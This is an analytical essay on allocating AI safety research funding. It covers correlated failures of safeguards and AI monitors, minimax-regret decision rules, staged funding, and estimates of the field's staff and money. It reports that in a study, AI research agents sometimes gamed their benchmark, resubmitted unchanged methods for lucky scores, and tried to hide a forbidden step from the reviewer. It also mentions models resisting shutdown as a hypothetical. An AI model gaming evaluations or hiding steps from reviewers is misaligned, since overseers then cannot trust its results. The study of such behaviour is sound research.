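Shared failures are also more common in extreme conditions. In *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) looked at failure records from nuclear plants. About 2 percent of all failures in a pair of components hit both, but the figure was about 22 percent when the cause was extreme environmental stress, such as debris blocking a plant's water intake. Safeguards that seem independent in ordinary use may therefore fail together in the unusual conditions that developers worry about most.

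### Independent builders, similar mistakes

Teams working separately can still make the same mistakes. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. According to Ganssle, who writes about software for engineers, 27 programmers each wrote a version, and each version went through a million tests. Many versions failed on the same inputs, and the researchers rejected independence with 99 percent confidence. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

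Programs can fail together without sharing any code if some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose a tenth of the inputs are hard, and each program has an independent 50 percent chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 5 percent of inputs, and any two fail together on 2.5 percent, ten times as often as they would if the failures were spread evenly over all inputs.

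Language models also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but accurate models tended to share errors even when their developers and designs differed. Using models from several companies therefore offers less protection than it seems to, and the problem may get worse as models improve.

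AI models from different companies can make highly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of the same events by models from three companies and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones, compared with 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2.

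This matters for safety techniques in which one AI judges another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. These measurements cover ordinary errors on test questions and forecasts, so they don't show that models would also miss the same dangerous behaviour. But they make it unwise to assume that two AI monitors are two independent safeguards.

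### Causes outside the technique

Agendas with very different methods can still depend on the same facts about the world, the most basic being how hard alignment is. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each agenda has a 50 percent chance of working if alignment is easy and a 10 percent chance if it is hard, or 30 percent overall. If two agendas succeed or fail independently once the difficulty is fixed, the chance that at least one works is 75 percent in the easy case and 19 percent in the hard case, which averages to 47 percent. If the agendas were fully independent, the chance would be 51 percent. Their outcomes have a correlation of about 0.19, although neither team influences the other.

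Safety bets can also fail together because they depend on the same approach to training. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation all start with a neural network that has already learned most of its abilities. If developers switched to systems that kept learning while people used them, much of the research on all three could lose value at once.

Timelines can also make unrelated projects fail together. If transformative AI arrives in three years, a theoretical agenda that needs ten years and a plan to train a generation of officials will both fail. A portfolio of these two projects would look diverse by subject but have no protection against an early arrival.

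Projects can also fail together because they share funders or people. Projects that depend on the same donor can all lose their funding at once, whatever their merits, as happened when FTX collapsed. Researchers who trained together and read the same work may share blind spots. If reviewers and grant-makers come from the same circle, a mistake can go unnoticed at every stage because they share the assumption behind it.

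The political climate affects almost every governance strategy and some technical ones. An administration that opposed regulation could weaken technical safety work by removing companies' reasons to adopt it.

Suppose a field has ten independent agendas, each with a 30 percent chance of working, and needs only one of them to work. The chance that at least one works is 97 percent. But if there is also a 20 percent chance that companies will refuse to adopt any of them, the chance of success falls to 78 percent. An eleventh agenda adds less than 1 percentage point. Raising the chance of adoption from 80 to 85 percent adds nearly 5 points, so the field gains more from work on adoption than from another agenda.

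### Can anyone estimate correlation before a failure?

Investors have often misjudged correlations, even with plenty of data. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and sold claims on the bundles. The safest claims lost money only if many borrowers defaulted together, so their ratings depended heavily on the assumed correlation between defaults. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) showed that, with modest errors in the estimated inputs, a security with the top AAA rating could default. Nickerson and Griffin (2017), in *Debt correlations in the wake of the financial crisis*, report that rating agencies had assumed a correlation of 0.01 for one common type of bundle and raised it to 0.03 after the crisis, while Nickerson and Griffin estimated 0.12.

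If two borrowers each have a 5 percent chance of default, and a claim loses money only if both do, the chance of a loss is 0.30 percent at a correlation of 0.01 and 0.82 percent at 0.12, nearly three times as high.

Nuclear engineers still struggle with their estimates too. Wishart and colleagues found that about a quarter of the entries in one dataset were so uncertain that engineers should treat the values as unknown, and suggested asking experts instead. AI safety researchers have no record of catastrophic failures, so they have to start by asking experts.

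Testing provides only limited evidence that two safeguards won't fail together. To be 95 percent confident that they do so less than once in a million uses, a developer needs about three million trials without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that neither experiments nor plausibility arguments can justify assuming independent failures when software has to be extremely reliable. The problem is worse for AI because the trials would be on today's models and the danger may come from later ones.

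Developers can still look for high correlations, which show up sooner. Suppose researchers deliberately build 100 flawed models and run two detection methods on all of them. Each method misses 20. If the misses were independent, both methods would miss about 4 of the same models. If they both miss 12, the correlation is:

(0.12 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

This is a warning even with only 100 models. A low figure is less reassuring, because flaws that researchers plant may be easier to find than accidental ones.

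The similarity between two models may also predict their shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a compression program to compare 38 models' answers to open-ended questions. Texts that share patterns compress into a smaller combined file, so the file's size indicates how different the models are. The researchers then checked whether this measure predicted which models would make the same mistakes on ten unrelated tests.

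Pairs of models that differed more tended to agree less on wrong answers, but the association was weak, at −0.216 on a scale from −1 to 1 after controlling for the models' capability and how similar their answers were in meaning. Chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers was about half as high among the most different pairs as among the most similar, though still above zero. A measure of how much models differ could help a developer choose between two AI monitors, but it could not show that either would catch a deceptive model.

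### When a less reliable technique is the better choice

Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. The nuclear model supports their argument. Adding a fourth layer that fails half the time, but independently of the others, lowers the chance of joint failure from 1.07 to 0.54 percent, far more than adding another layer like the first three would.

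The general rule is to judge a new safeguard by how often it fails when the existing ones have failed. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. One candidate fails only 5 percent of the time overall, but 30 percent of the time when the existing safeguard fails, so together they let 3 percent of dangers through. A second candidate fails 20 percent of the time, independently of the existing safeguard, so that pair lets through 2 percent. The second candidate is the better addition despite being less reliable, though a developer who could use only one safeguard should choose the first candidate.

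Under the rule, reliability also includes the chance of adoption. If there is only a 50 percent chance that companies will use the independent technique, the chance that it protects anyone when the existing safeguard fails is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent. The pair then lets through an average of 6 percent of dangers, twice as many as a pair with the correlated technique, which companies are certain to use. Uncertain adoption is the difficulty with Scientist AI. Techniques that seem independent can also interfere with each other. If adding debate to a model's training made representation engineering harder to apply, the pair could do worse than their separate ratings suggest.

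For a research funder, the comparison also depends on how uncertain the correlation is. Suppose an unfamiliar technique has a 50 percent chance of being independent of the existing safeguard, with a 20 percent failure rate, and a 50 percent chance of failing whenever the safeguard does. It then fails in 60 percent of the cases where the safeguard has failed (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1), and the pair again lets through 6 percent on average. A cheap experiment on deliberately flawed models could show which possibility is true before the funder pays for the full programme. Dung and Mai add that a field can keep some methods in reserve. If models began to resist being shut down, for example, developers would benefit from having another training method ready.

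## Choosing when payoffs cannot be measured

An inexpensive experiment can show that two detection methods miss the same flaws, but no experiment has yet shown how much either method reduces the risk of catastrophe, and that reduction is what a safety funder wants to buy.

Unlike investors, safety funders have only one history to learn from, and even a good outcome will teach them little about whether an agenda worked. Suppose an agenda, if it works, cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 15 percent. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 85 percent if the agenda works and 80 percent if it doesn't. A funder who thought the agenda had a 50 percent chance of working, and then saw AI go well, should raise that estimate only to about 51.5 percent.

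Investors can express every result in dollars, but safety projects produce things as different as a finding about how models store facts, a test for deception and a clause in a law. Risk reduction would be a natural common unit, but nobody can observe it. The final outcome will also come too late to guide anyone, because the field will have spent its money by then.

### Stand-ins for the real payoff

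Funders make do with substitutes, such as expert opinion, test scores and judgments made in hindsight.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety work from 1 to 5 on whether solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. The researchers also rated whether spending $10 million on the area over two years would bring measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave each area a "promise" score out of 25. Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow came first with 21.25, and six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities.

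The ranking is based on few answers. Of 515 researchers invited, 53 took part, and the top area's score comes from three ratings of importance and four of tractability. If raters typically differ by a point, an average of three ratings has a standard error of about 0.6, which is more than the half-point gap in importance between the first and fifth areas. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional.

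The scores record only how strongly people agree with a statement, so an area that scores 20 need not remove twice as much risk as one that scores 10. The two-year limit also counts against work that would take longer. Respondents rated eight areas, including work on getting models to reveal what they know, as highly important but out of reach at that scale. Most respondents rated areas in which they had expertise, and people who have spent years on a subject may overrate it.

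Expert judgment can do poorly when someone checks it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed experts pairs of research ideas, some about alignment, and asked which idea in each pair had scored better on a set of benchmarks. Majority votes by panels of five experts were right on 48.9 percent of 45 pairs, slightly below chance. The researchers had chosen a hard set, and with so few pairs the panels' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34 to 64 percent. Still, individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75 percent of the time, so agreement among experts is weak evidence that they are right.

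Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier comparisons, and it got 64.4 percent of the same pairs right. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar method to public leaderboards. Such forecasts could help a funder decide which experiments to run first, but they predict benchmark scores, which are a stand-in for the actual payoff.

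Medical research has a much longer record of grant decisions. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) covers 102,740 grants from the US National Institutes of Health that reviewers had placed in the top fifth of applications. Within that group, review scores explained only about 1 percent of the variation in how often the resulting papers were cited. If the agency had funded only the better-scoring half, it would have kept just 58 percent of the grants whose papers were cited more than most.

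Other evidence is more favourable to reviewers. Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, found a moderate correlation between review scores and citations for 227 projects from one programme. But *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) found that the scores of accepted papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had almost no correlation with later citations. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) attributes this partly to the narrow range of scores among accepted papers, and concludes that peer review does noticeably better than chance.

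Together these studies suggest that reviewers can weed out bad proposals but can't rank the good ones. Fang and colleagues therefore suggested that reviewers identify the best fifth of proposals and then choose among them at random, and *Research Funding* argues for such a lottery. Krakovna's proposal for AI safety works the same way.

Benchmarks give faster feedback than citations do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce misbehaviour in small language models. Methods tuned on several benchmarks also did better on a benchmark the agents never saw, but methods tuned on only one did not, so a funder should distrust a gain on a single test.

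It is less certain whether tests predict behaviour outside the laboratory. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The new tests may catch the same problem next time, but they will not catch problems that nobody thought to test for.

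Judging past research doesn't require a forecast, but someone still has to decide what counted as success. Anthropic values the early research on human feedback for the methods it led to, while Dung and Mai stress how the resulting technique could fail. Both views can be right, and nobody yet knows whether the research made catastrophe less likely.

### Rules that need no probabilities

Some decision rules don't require knowing how likely each scenario is. Suppose a funder can prepare for AI that arrives fast, prepare for AI that arrives slowly, or split its effort evenly between the two. The table shows how many points of risk each choice would remove.

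| Choice | If AI comes fast | If AI comes slowly | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on fast AI | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Bet on slow AI | 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Half on each | 5.5 | 7 | 5 |

Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best one available in the same circumstances. If AI comes slowly, the bet on fast AI removes 2 points and the bet on slow AI would have removed 12, so the regret of betting on fast AI is 10. The minimax regret rule selects the choice whose worst regret is smallest, which here is the split. If the funder can divide the money in any proportion, the best division under this rule is about 47 percent for fast AI and 53 percent for slow AI, with a worst regret of about 4.7.

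Under a rule called maximin, the funder picks the choice whose worst result is highest. The worst results are 2, 1 and 5.5, so maximin also favors the split. But if the funder adds a scenario in which nothing works, every choice has a worst result of zero, and maximin cannot rank them. Minimax regret ranks them as before, because every choice has zero regret in that scenario. That makes it useful in AI safety, where some people think alignment may be impossible.

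An expected-value maximiser needs p, the chance that AI comes fast:

bet on fast AI: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p
bet on slow AI: p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 11p
half on each: 5.5p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 1.5p

The value of the split is always the average of the other two options' values, so it can never beat both. The funder should bet on slow AI if p is below 10/19, or about 53 percent, and on fast AI if p is higher. At exactly 10/19, all three choices are equally good.

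Diminishing returns change this. Suppose half the money achieves more than half as much, so the split removes 7 points if AI comes fast and 8 if it comes slowly. If p is the chance of fast AI, the split's expected value is 8 − p. That is higher than the 2 + 8p from betting on fast AI when p is below two-thirds, and higher than the expected value of betting on slow AI when p is above 0.4. The split therefore has the highest expected value when the chance of fast AI is between 40 and 67 percent. It is also the minimax regret choice, with a worst regret of 4, so a funder whose estimate falls in that range doesn't have to decide which rule is right.

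### Objections to minimax regret

Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but it does require payoffs, and the payoffs in the table are guesses. With linear returns, it would put everything on slow AI if that bet removed more than 20 points instead of 12. Economists who use regret to choose policies usually have data to estimate payoffs. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of that work, defines regret as the average welfare lost by recommending a policy chosen from a sample instead of the best one, but safety funders have no such sample.

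The rule also leaves out any probabilities people have. If the chance of fast AI is only 5 percent, the bet on slow AI removes 11.45 points on average and the split removes 6.9, yet minimax regret still selects the split. A sensible compromise is to apply the rule only to the odds the funder finds credible. If these run from 5 to 30 percent, the bet on slow AI is best throughout. If they run from 30 to 70 percent, the rule selects the split, whose worst expected regret is 2.15, compared with 3.3 for the bet on slow AI and 4.3 for the bet on fast AI. Since published timeline forecasts differ by decades, many funders will have a wide range.

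A further objection is that an option nobody wants can change the choice. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that would remove 20 points if AI comes fast and none if it comes slowly. The worst regrets are now:

| Choice | Regret if AI comes fast | Regret if AI comes slowly | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on fast AI | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bet on slow AI | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Half on each | 14.5 | 5 | 14.5 |
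| Crash programme | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The funder rejects the crash programme but switches from the split to the bet on fast AI, even though neither of those two options has changed. A defender could reply that the proposal shows how much more people could achieve if AI comes fast. But that is a reason to consider the crash programme itself, and ranking by expected value would keep the original three choices in the same order.

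Regret is also hard to interpret. *Producing Policy Recommendations* suggests treating worst-case regret as the most compensation that a policymaker might have to pay. That interpretation fails for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to compensate.

### Fixing a safety share in advance

Gan applies minimax regret to a regulator who must decide how a company divides its compute before anyone knows how well safety research works. The model covers 13 possibilities. In some, safety research is much less productive than expected, or its findings are less useful for stronger models. In others, danger continues after the company finishes its most capable system, or safety research also makes AI more capable, which Gan calls spillover.

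The regulator must choose one fixed split of compute that stays within the limits on lost service and delay under all 13 possibilities. For each possibility, the resulting risk of catastrophe is compared with the lowest risk the regulator could have achieved by knowing in advance which possibility was true. In the main case, the chosen rule gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety (up from 5 percent without the rule) and the rest to customers.

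| How safety research turns out | Risk without the rule | Risk with the rule | Regret, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 |
| 1.5 times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0 |
| With spillover | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |
| Danger continues afterwards | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0 |

Without spillover, the regulator loses almost nothing by not knowing how productive safety research is. It can work out in advance which divisions of the budget customers will accept and the timetable allows, and the best of these is nearly the same however productive the research is. Across all the budgets and cases Gan tested, the regret without spillover never exceeds 0.28 points.

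With spillover, safety research speeds up AI development, so it costs customers less than the regulator thought, and a regulator who knew this could have afforded more of it. The worst regret across the 13 possibilities is 5.9 points in the main case and ranges from 4.8 to 8.4 points across the budgets and cases.

A rule with zero regret can still leave a high risk of disaster. If safety research is a quarter as productive as expected, the risk stays near 97 percent, yet regret is zero because no feasible rule does better. Regret also depends on the scale used to measure risk. Cutting the risk from 99 to 98 percent and cutting it from 50 to 49 percent are both gains of one point, but the first doubles the chance of survival. Gan acknowledges that measuring regret in cumulative hazard instead could rank the rules differently.

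The result depends on a 75 percent starting risk, taken from a forecasting group's worked example, and on a fixed pattern of danger. The model covers one company, leaves out how rivals would respond, and allows only divisions that stay constant over time. It treats safety research as a single activity, so it can't be used to choose which agendas to fund. Still, the result suggests that people can agree on a larger safety budget before they agree on how to spend it.

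### Spread early, learn, then concentrate

Gan also calculates the value of learning the truth before committing. Finding out whether there is spillover would cut the worst regret from 5.9 points to zero. The worst regret would stay at 5.9 if the regulator instead found out whether safety research is unproductive, because the regulator would choose much the same division either way.

Diversifying reduces how much a funder can gain from learning more. In the example of fast and slow AI, with linear returns and even odds, the best choice removes 6.5 points on average. A funder who knew in advance how fast AI would come would remove 10 or 12 points, an average of 11, so the information is worth 4.5 points. With diminishing returns, the split removes 7.5 points on average, and the information is worth only 3.5.

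Staged funding uses this logic. A funder first spreads money over several agendas, then puts most of the remaining money into the one with the best early results. Suppose exactly one of four agendas rests on the right assumptions. Agenda A has a 40 percent chance of being right, and the others have 20 percent each. Only money spent on the right agenda does good, at one unit of good per unit of money. Putting 100 units into A then does 40 units of good on average.

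Alternatively, the funder could give 5 units to each agenda, run a trial, and put the remaining 80 into the winner. If the trial picks the right agenda with probability a, the average is:

5 + 80a

Staging does 85 units of good on average with a perfect trial and 53 with one that is right 60 percent of the time. It beats putting everything into A as long as the trial is right more than about 44 percent of the time. If the results are unclear, the funder can still put the remaining 80 units into A and do 37 units of good on average, only 3 fewer than by backing A from the start.

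The larger danger is a misleading trial. Some agendas quickly produce good-looking results whether or not they make AI safer. Choosing between agendas based on such results can be worse than choosing at random. If the trial points to the right agenda only 10 percent of the time, a funder who follows it will do 13 units of good instead of 40. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how this could happen when AI systems do the research. Alignment includes many loosely defined tasks that are hard to check, so the results could look compelling while containing errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving developers confident that a dangerous system was safe.

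Time also limits staging. Suppose the trial takes a year, the funder spends the 100 units evenly over the time available, and the trial is right 60 percent of the time.

| Time available | Units spent on the trial | Average good done |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 56.5 |
| 5 years | 20 | 53.0 |
| 2 years | 50 | 42.5 |
| 18 months | 67 | 36.7 |

With two years left, staging is only slightly better than backing A from the start, and with 18 months it is worse. The funder could shorten the trial, but results from a shorter trial are usually less reliable. Thresholds cause a similar problem if 5 units are too few for any agenda to produce informative results.

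The example also leaves out a risk of concentrating on the winner, which is that the agendas that do well may share an assumption that fails for later models. The funder should therefore keep a small group working on an agenda with different assumptions, ready to expand.

### Can AI researchers make payoffs measurable?

Staged funding would work much better if trials took hours instead of years. In an August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues showed that this is already possible for some kinds of alignment research. They studied ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

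For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying each one on a small model for about 30 minutes, and sharing their results. Their score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance that a method closed. A method failed if it clearly lowered the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

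For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers 20 percent.

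The comparison gives the agents an advantage. The researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, so noise alone would raise it. Chen and colleagues say the comparison is not direct. Anthropic makes the model that ran the agents, and its researchers took part in the study. The company's *Alignment Science Blog* reports an earlier success of the same kind, in which agents outperformed people at training a strong model supervised only by a weaker one.

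The cost is less open to dispute. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding computing power for training, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day at $1,200. This clearly meets Nelson's condition for parallel projects, that prototypes be cheap compared with the finished system.

However, many attempts do not necessarily amount to many independent bets. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, but they tended to settle on whatever approach dominated the literature. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 percent used the same family of training techniques. If a shared approach has a hidden flaw, trying 150 versions of it gives little protection. Chen and colleagues also tried accepting only methods that an AI judge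 rated as novel. In a simulated audit of the models' behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results. This may be a reason to spend less on people who propose fixes for well-understood failures. It doesn't mean fewer people are needed overall, because the agents could not have started until people had chosen the failures and checked the benchmarks.

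Chen and colleagues also found agents gaming the measure in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In others, agents built training data to imitate a benchmark or tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. No cheating attempt became a reported result, but the researchers warn that agents more intent on high scores could do more damage.

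In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours. The resulting model scored 65 percent on a simulated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The method may therefore help with advanced systems, although the researchers don't know whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks.

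These payoffs are measurable because someone has already described the failure and built a test for it. A funder could now leave much of the work on such failures to agents and spend more on finding unknown failures and building good tests. The agents' speed also depends on short experiments. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked on its own for three days, five agents, each running one trial at a time, would need 90 days to try 150 methods. With 150 agents, the trials would take three days, but no agent could use the others' results in its own trial.

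## How safety effort is divided now

Whether safety effort should be spread more or less widely depends on how the field divides its people and money now. Ord suspects that the field leans too far towards short timelines, but admits that the full portfolio is hard to know. The public counts are rough and define safety work in different ways, so conclusions are most reliable when several counts support them.

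### People

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post from September 2025, estimates that there are about 1,100 full-time workers. Of these, 604 do technical research and 500 work on governance, advocacy and similar tasks. The author made an intuitive guess after looking at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. An uncorrected version, which listed one organisation twice, gives 620 technical workers.

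The technical organisations on the list divide as follows:

| Type of work | Full-time workers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, mostly experimental | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Language-model safety | 82 | 14% |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Everything else | 60 | 10% |

Each organisation appears under a single heading, which distorts the shares. All 40 of Anthropic's workers count as interpretability researchers, although the company does several other kinds of safety research. Moving them to the miscellaneous row would cut interpretability from 20 to 14 percent.

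The headcounts are also a poor guide to growth. The post fits a growth rate of 21 percent a year for technical staff and about 30 percent for other staff, but the author's 2022 totals of 300 and 100 imply 26 and 71 percent. The gap exists partly because the fitted model assumes that every organisation has been its present size since the year it began, which inflates past headcounts. The author also found more organisations in 2025 than in 2022, so the higher rates are probably too high.

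The biggest uncertainty is how many safety workers the AI companies employ. The post lists 90 technical safety workers in total at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Yet *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), an annual survey by the research group Arb, puts more than 500 full-time workers "in some sense" on iterative alignment alone. Iterative alignment means adjusting a model's training to improve its output, and it is largely the job of the teams that prepare models for release.

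Someone who trains a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests is doing both safety work and product work. If counting these people raised the number of company workers from 90 to 500, the technical total would rise to about 1,000 people, half of them working on one agenda. Whether the field looks concentrated therefore depends heavily on whether these people are counted.

### Published research

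The Arb survey covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. The reviewers collected more than 2,000 links, kept about 700, and sorted them into research agendas, spending about two hours on each entry. Their lists of outputs add up as follows:

| Group of agendas | Agendas | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying and controlling models' behaviour | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 26% |
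| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Groups of AI systems and people | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to make AI safe | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Designs meant to be safe from the start | 3 | 13 | 2% |

The total of 772 outputs counts some papers more than once because the same paper can appear under several agendas. A short blog post counts as much as a year-long experiment, and unpublished company research doesn't count. The survey also leaves out policy, misuse and most work on restraining AI's capabilities.

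Individual entries in the survey can be unreliable. Researchers at one company reported that the company's entry listed titles that didn't exist, apparently invented by a language model. Staffing estimates are also wide, such as the 2 to 20 full-time workers on weak-to-strong generalisation given on the survey's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025).

### Money

Estimates of even a single funder's spending depend on what is counted. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before, according to the organization's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The 2025 figure is $351 million with security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) included. Manifund instead added up the public grants of two of Coefficient Giving's funds and got about $400 million.

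The totals also go out of date quickly. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Coefficient Giving has since reported a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant exceeds the total its technical safety team gave in 2025 across more than 200 grants.

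Manifund's bulletin allows a rough comparison between funders. These are the nine with figures for both years, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Four others | 16 | 50 |
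| Total | 541 | 1,780 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share falls from 74 to 56 percent, so the field is becoming less dependent on its largest funder. But the three largest funders provide about 90 percent of the money in both years.

There are fewer independent donors than funds. The investor Jaan Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and, with others, for a new fund, Lightcone Commons. Dustin Moskovitz also contributes to Lightcone Commons, and Good Ventures, his foundation with his wife, Cari Tuna, is Coefficient Giving's main source of money. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors. If the proportion was the same for AI, Moskovitz and Tuna supplied about 59 percent of the 2025 total in the table.

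### Who decides

No one decides how all AI safety effort is divided. Coefficient Giving comes closest, but its chief executive writes that it has no single theory of how to make AI go well and spreads its bets across many possible futures. It has traditionally tried to equalise marginal returns across its areas. The chief executive now wants staff to spend more time creating new organisations, because many of its best grants required someone to recruit a founder first.

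This gives individual grantmakers a lot of influence. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. Other funders have fewer staff relative to the money they give. By Manifund's staff counts, Coefficient Giving expects to give about $14 million in 2026 for each of its 70 AI safety staff, while Longview Philanthropy would give about $27 million for each of its 13. Manifund lists two full-time staff at the OpenAI Foundation, who would have to distribute $125 million each. A funder in that position will tend to favour large grants to organisations it already knows.

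Small funds make many more grants per dollar. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 with about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000, while Coefficient Giving made 226 with about $400 million, an average of $1.8 million. Manifund also lets its advisers choose grants independently. Small grants add little to the field's total funding, but they give people with unfamiliar ideas other places to apply.

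Companies choose their own safety work, and they can most easily justify work that also makes models more useful to customers. Governments can dominate a category with one decision. Britain's AI Security Institute accounts for 50 of the 100 evaluation workers in the 2025 headcount, so a change in British policy could halve or double that category. ARIA has likewise funded formal verification, which companies have largely neglected.

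Researchers make the remaining choices, within limits set by training programmes and employers. MATS, the largest training programme on Coefficient Giving's list of successes, admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants. It reports that more than 80 percent of its former fellows now work full-time in AI safety and security. The mentors it selects therefore influence which agendas new researchers come to see as promising.

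### Wealth that rises with AI

Much of the money that could enter the field comes from AI companies, through the OpenAI Foundation and the pledges of Anthropic's co-founders. Safety funders and AI companies have long been connected. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor, who then became DeepMind's first investor.

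Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion of shares in an AI company. If AI advances quickly, the shares triple in value and the foundation has two years to spend the money, so it can spend $15 billion a year. If progress stalls, the shares halve and the money has to last twenty years, so it can spend $250 million a year. The foundation would have sixty times as much to spend each year in the fast case.

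An altruist might want that, if money does the most good when danger is close. But money can't quickly produce experienced researchers or new institutions, which is why Coefficient Giving thinks a dollar an organisation receives now is worth more than one it receives in two years. The foundation would have the least money in the slow case, when people have time to build new fields. Selling half the shares today would reduce the gap from sixty times to about twenty-seven times. Committing money now to organisations with long plans would have a similar effect.

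Donors' wealth in AI shares may also influence which work they fund. A successful campaign to slow AI would probably lower the value of those shares. Donors can set that aside, and some may sincerely believe that a slowdown is unwise. Still, a field that depends on these donors should be careful about treating a lack of funding as evidence that an idea is bad.

### Too many similar agendas?

The figures best support the complaint that too many agendas rest on the same assumptions. Work on models' behaviour, interpretability and evaluations makes up 79 percent of the outputs in the Arb survey, and most of it studies current models or methods close to them. The headcount, which uses a different method, shows a similar concentration. Interpretability, evaluations and language-model safety employ half of the technical workers, and the miscellaneous category is also mostly experimental.

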